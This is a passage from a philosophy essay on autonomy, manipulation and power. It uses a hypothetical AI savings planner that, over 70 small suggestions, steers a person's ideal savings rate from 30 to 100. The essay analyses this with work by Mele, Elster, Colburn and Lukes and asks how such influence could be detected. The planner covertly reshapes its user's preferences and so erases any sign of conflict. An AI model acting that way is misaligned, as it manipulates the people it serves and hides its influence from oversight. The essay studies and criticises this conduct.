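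Fischer and Ravizza do require a certain past. Under their ownership condition, people must have learned from evidence that they are fair targets for praise and blame. Mele replies with the example of Phil, a generous man who has concluded from philosophy that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. His new belief does not rest on his experience, but it would be odd to deny him credit for the work for that reason.

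A savings planner resembles an instant agent because it has all its goals on the first day it runs. If goals had to develop over time to be an agent's own, the planner's goals would not be its own. They could still govern the pair, so whether a component's goals are its own is a separate question from whether the composite pursues them.

### Seventy small suggestions

Suppose the planner made 70 suggestions, each raising the person's ideal by one point, and the person considered and accepted every one. Mele's condition doesn't cover this because the change was not sudden. Christman's conditions do, but the result depends on what we count as the process. A person who paid attention to the step from 30 to 31 would probably not have resisted it, but one who saw at 30 that the steps would lead to 100 probably would have.

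These answers differ widely. The person's loss is the square of the distance between the rate and their ideal. Measured against the current ideal, each of the 70 steps is one point too high and adds a loss of 1, for a total of 70. Measured against the original ideal, a rate of 100 gives a loss of 70² = 4,900. Measured against the final ideal, it gives a loss of zero.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, asks when people must endorse their preferences to count as autonomous. If they must endorse them while they have them, addicts may qualify. If they must have endorsed them earlier, many devoted parents won't qualify, because before they had children they would not have endorsed the preferences they have now. He doesn't offer a solution, but he shows why later approval isn't enough. In his example, someone is firmly against adopting a child. The government uses subliminal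 messages and emotional blackmail until the person agrees to adopt. Months later the person loves the child, learns about the government's methods, and is glad they were used.

This person passes a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without removing options. People pass if they are happy to have been influenced once they know how it was done. The savings planner would pass too, because someone whose ideal is 100 will be grateful to whoever moved them from 30. When an influence produces both the preference and the approval, the approval is poor evidence that the influence was harmless.

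### Education and sour grapes

Teachers, parents and friends also change what people value, often one small step at a time. The person's original ideal of 30 must have come from somewhere. McKenna thinks the values children start with are "just dumb luck", so it makes no difference how they acquired the ones behind the first actions for which they are responsible. Mele disagrees. He imagines that manipulators replace the values of Mickey, a kind little boy, with those of a rascal overnight. It would be unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next morning, partly because he had already begun to shape his old values by learning from what happened when he acted on them. Unlike most education, the manipulation left him no room to do this.

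The person's ideal can change without a change in their values. If the planner shows that rents will double, someone who wants a secure old age will want to save more for the same purpose. Persuasion that only informs, like the tests a proposer commissions for a vetoer, works this way. Because new information can change people's answers, it is hard to measure an AI system's influence on what they value. An experimenter who asked people for their ideal savings rate before and after a conversation with an AI adviser might record a rise of ten points without knowing whether they valued saving more or only expected higher rents. The experimenter could learn more by correcting the adviser's forecast afterwards to see whether the answers fell back, and by asking again some months later.

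Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if it changes unconsciously because the alternatives are out of reach, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He thinks such preferences threaten autonomy, and he contrasts them with character planning, in which people knowingly train themselves to be content with what they can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explains the difference. The difference can't just be that one process is unconscious, because people don't consciously cultivate hunger or tiredness either, and wanting dinner doesn't threaten anyone's autonomy.

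Colburn proposes that the trouble is covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain what a person wants only while it stays hidden from them. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream between the frames of a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and think it is because ice cream is nice. Once they know about the advertisements, they may find a reason of their own to want it, or they may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving, but either way the explanation has changed. The fox likewise can't go on thinking the grapes are sour if it knows it thinks so only because it can't reach them.

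If the planner gave the person accurate figures on the cost of nursing homes, the person could know exactly how the figures had changed their mind and still stand by the result. If its suggestions worked because it always listed the higher rate first, they would depend on the person not noticing the order. Many cases will fall in between. The planner might give 70 good reasons to save more and never mention a reason to spend. Each suggestion would pass the test, but the series might work only as long as the person didn't realise how the planner had chosen them, so the test has to cover the whole series.

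Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, objects that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. He may be right that such influence can leave someone with a good preference. For example, a person tricked into eating vegetables may be better off for it. But a preference that is good for the person can still serve someone else's plan.

Covert influence doesn't always serve a plan, however. Nobody put the grapes out of reach to make the fox give up on them. Similarly, if the law made it impossible to save less than 60 percent, and the person came to despise restaurants and holidays, they would have an adaptive preference that nobody intended. To show that the planner's goals shaped the person's preferences, we need evidence that the suggestions would have been different if the planner had wanted something else.

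### Power without a conflict

Steven Lukes argued that power has three dimensions. The first is winning open disputes, which Dahl's definition covers. The second is keeping an issue from coming up for decision, and the third is shaping what people want so that they never see anything to dispute. The planner has had a great deal of power over the person in this third sense.

Suppose the person again has only a veto, with a default of zero. The planner can get up to twice the person's ideal, so as the ideal rises from 30 to 50, the rate rises from 60 to 100. The planner now gets the rate it wants after only 20 suggestions. The other 50 suggestions don't change the rate, but they reduce the person's loss from 2,500 to zero, which removes the only sign that the two components ever disagreed.

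The conflict test then finds nothing, and asking what would happen if one component's goals changed doesn't help either. Suppose again that the person can set any rate. If the planner's ideal dropped to 80 today, the rate would stay at 100, but if the person's ideal dropped to 30, the rate would drop. Both results suggest that the person's goals prevail, which is correct about today. But each comparison changes one component's goals while holding the other's fixed, so it leaves out any effect that one component's goals have on the other's.

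To detect the planner's influence, we have to change its goal at an earlier date and see whether the person's ideal would change too. If the planner's goal had been 40 percent when it began, it would have stopped after ten suggestions, and the person would now want 40. But if the person would have reached 100 whatever the planner's goal was, perhaps after watching a parent run out of money, then the person's ideal matches the planner's goal only by coincidence.

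Nobody can rerun those years, but the person could try a year without the planner, or with one that recommends spending. If the ideal moves back towards 30, the planner had been keeping it high. If it stays at 100, it may still have come from the planner, just as Beth would keep studying after the neuroscientists had left.
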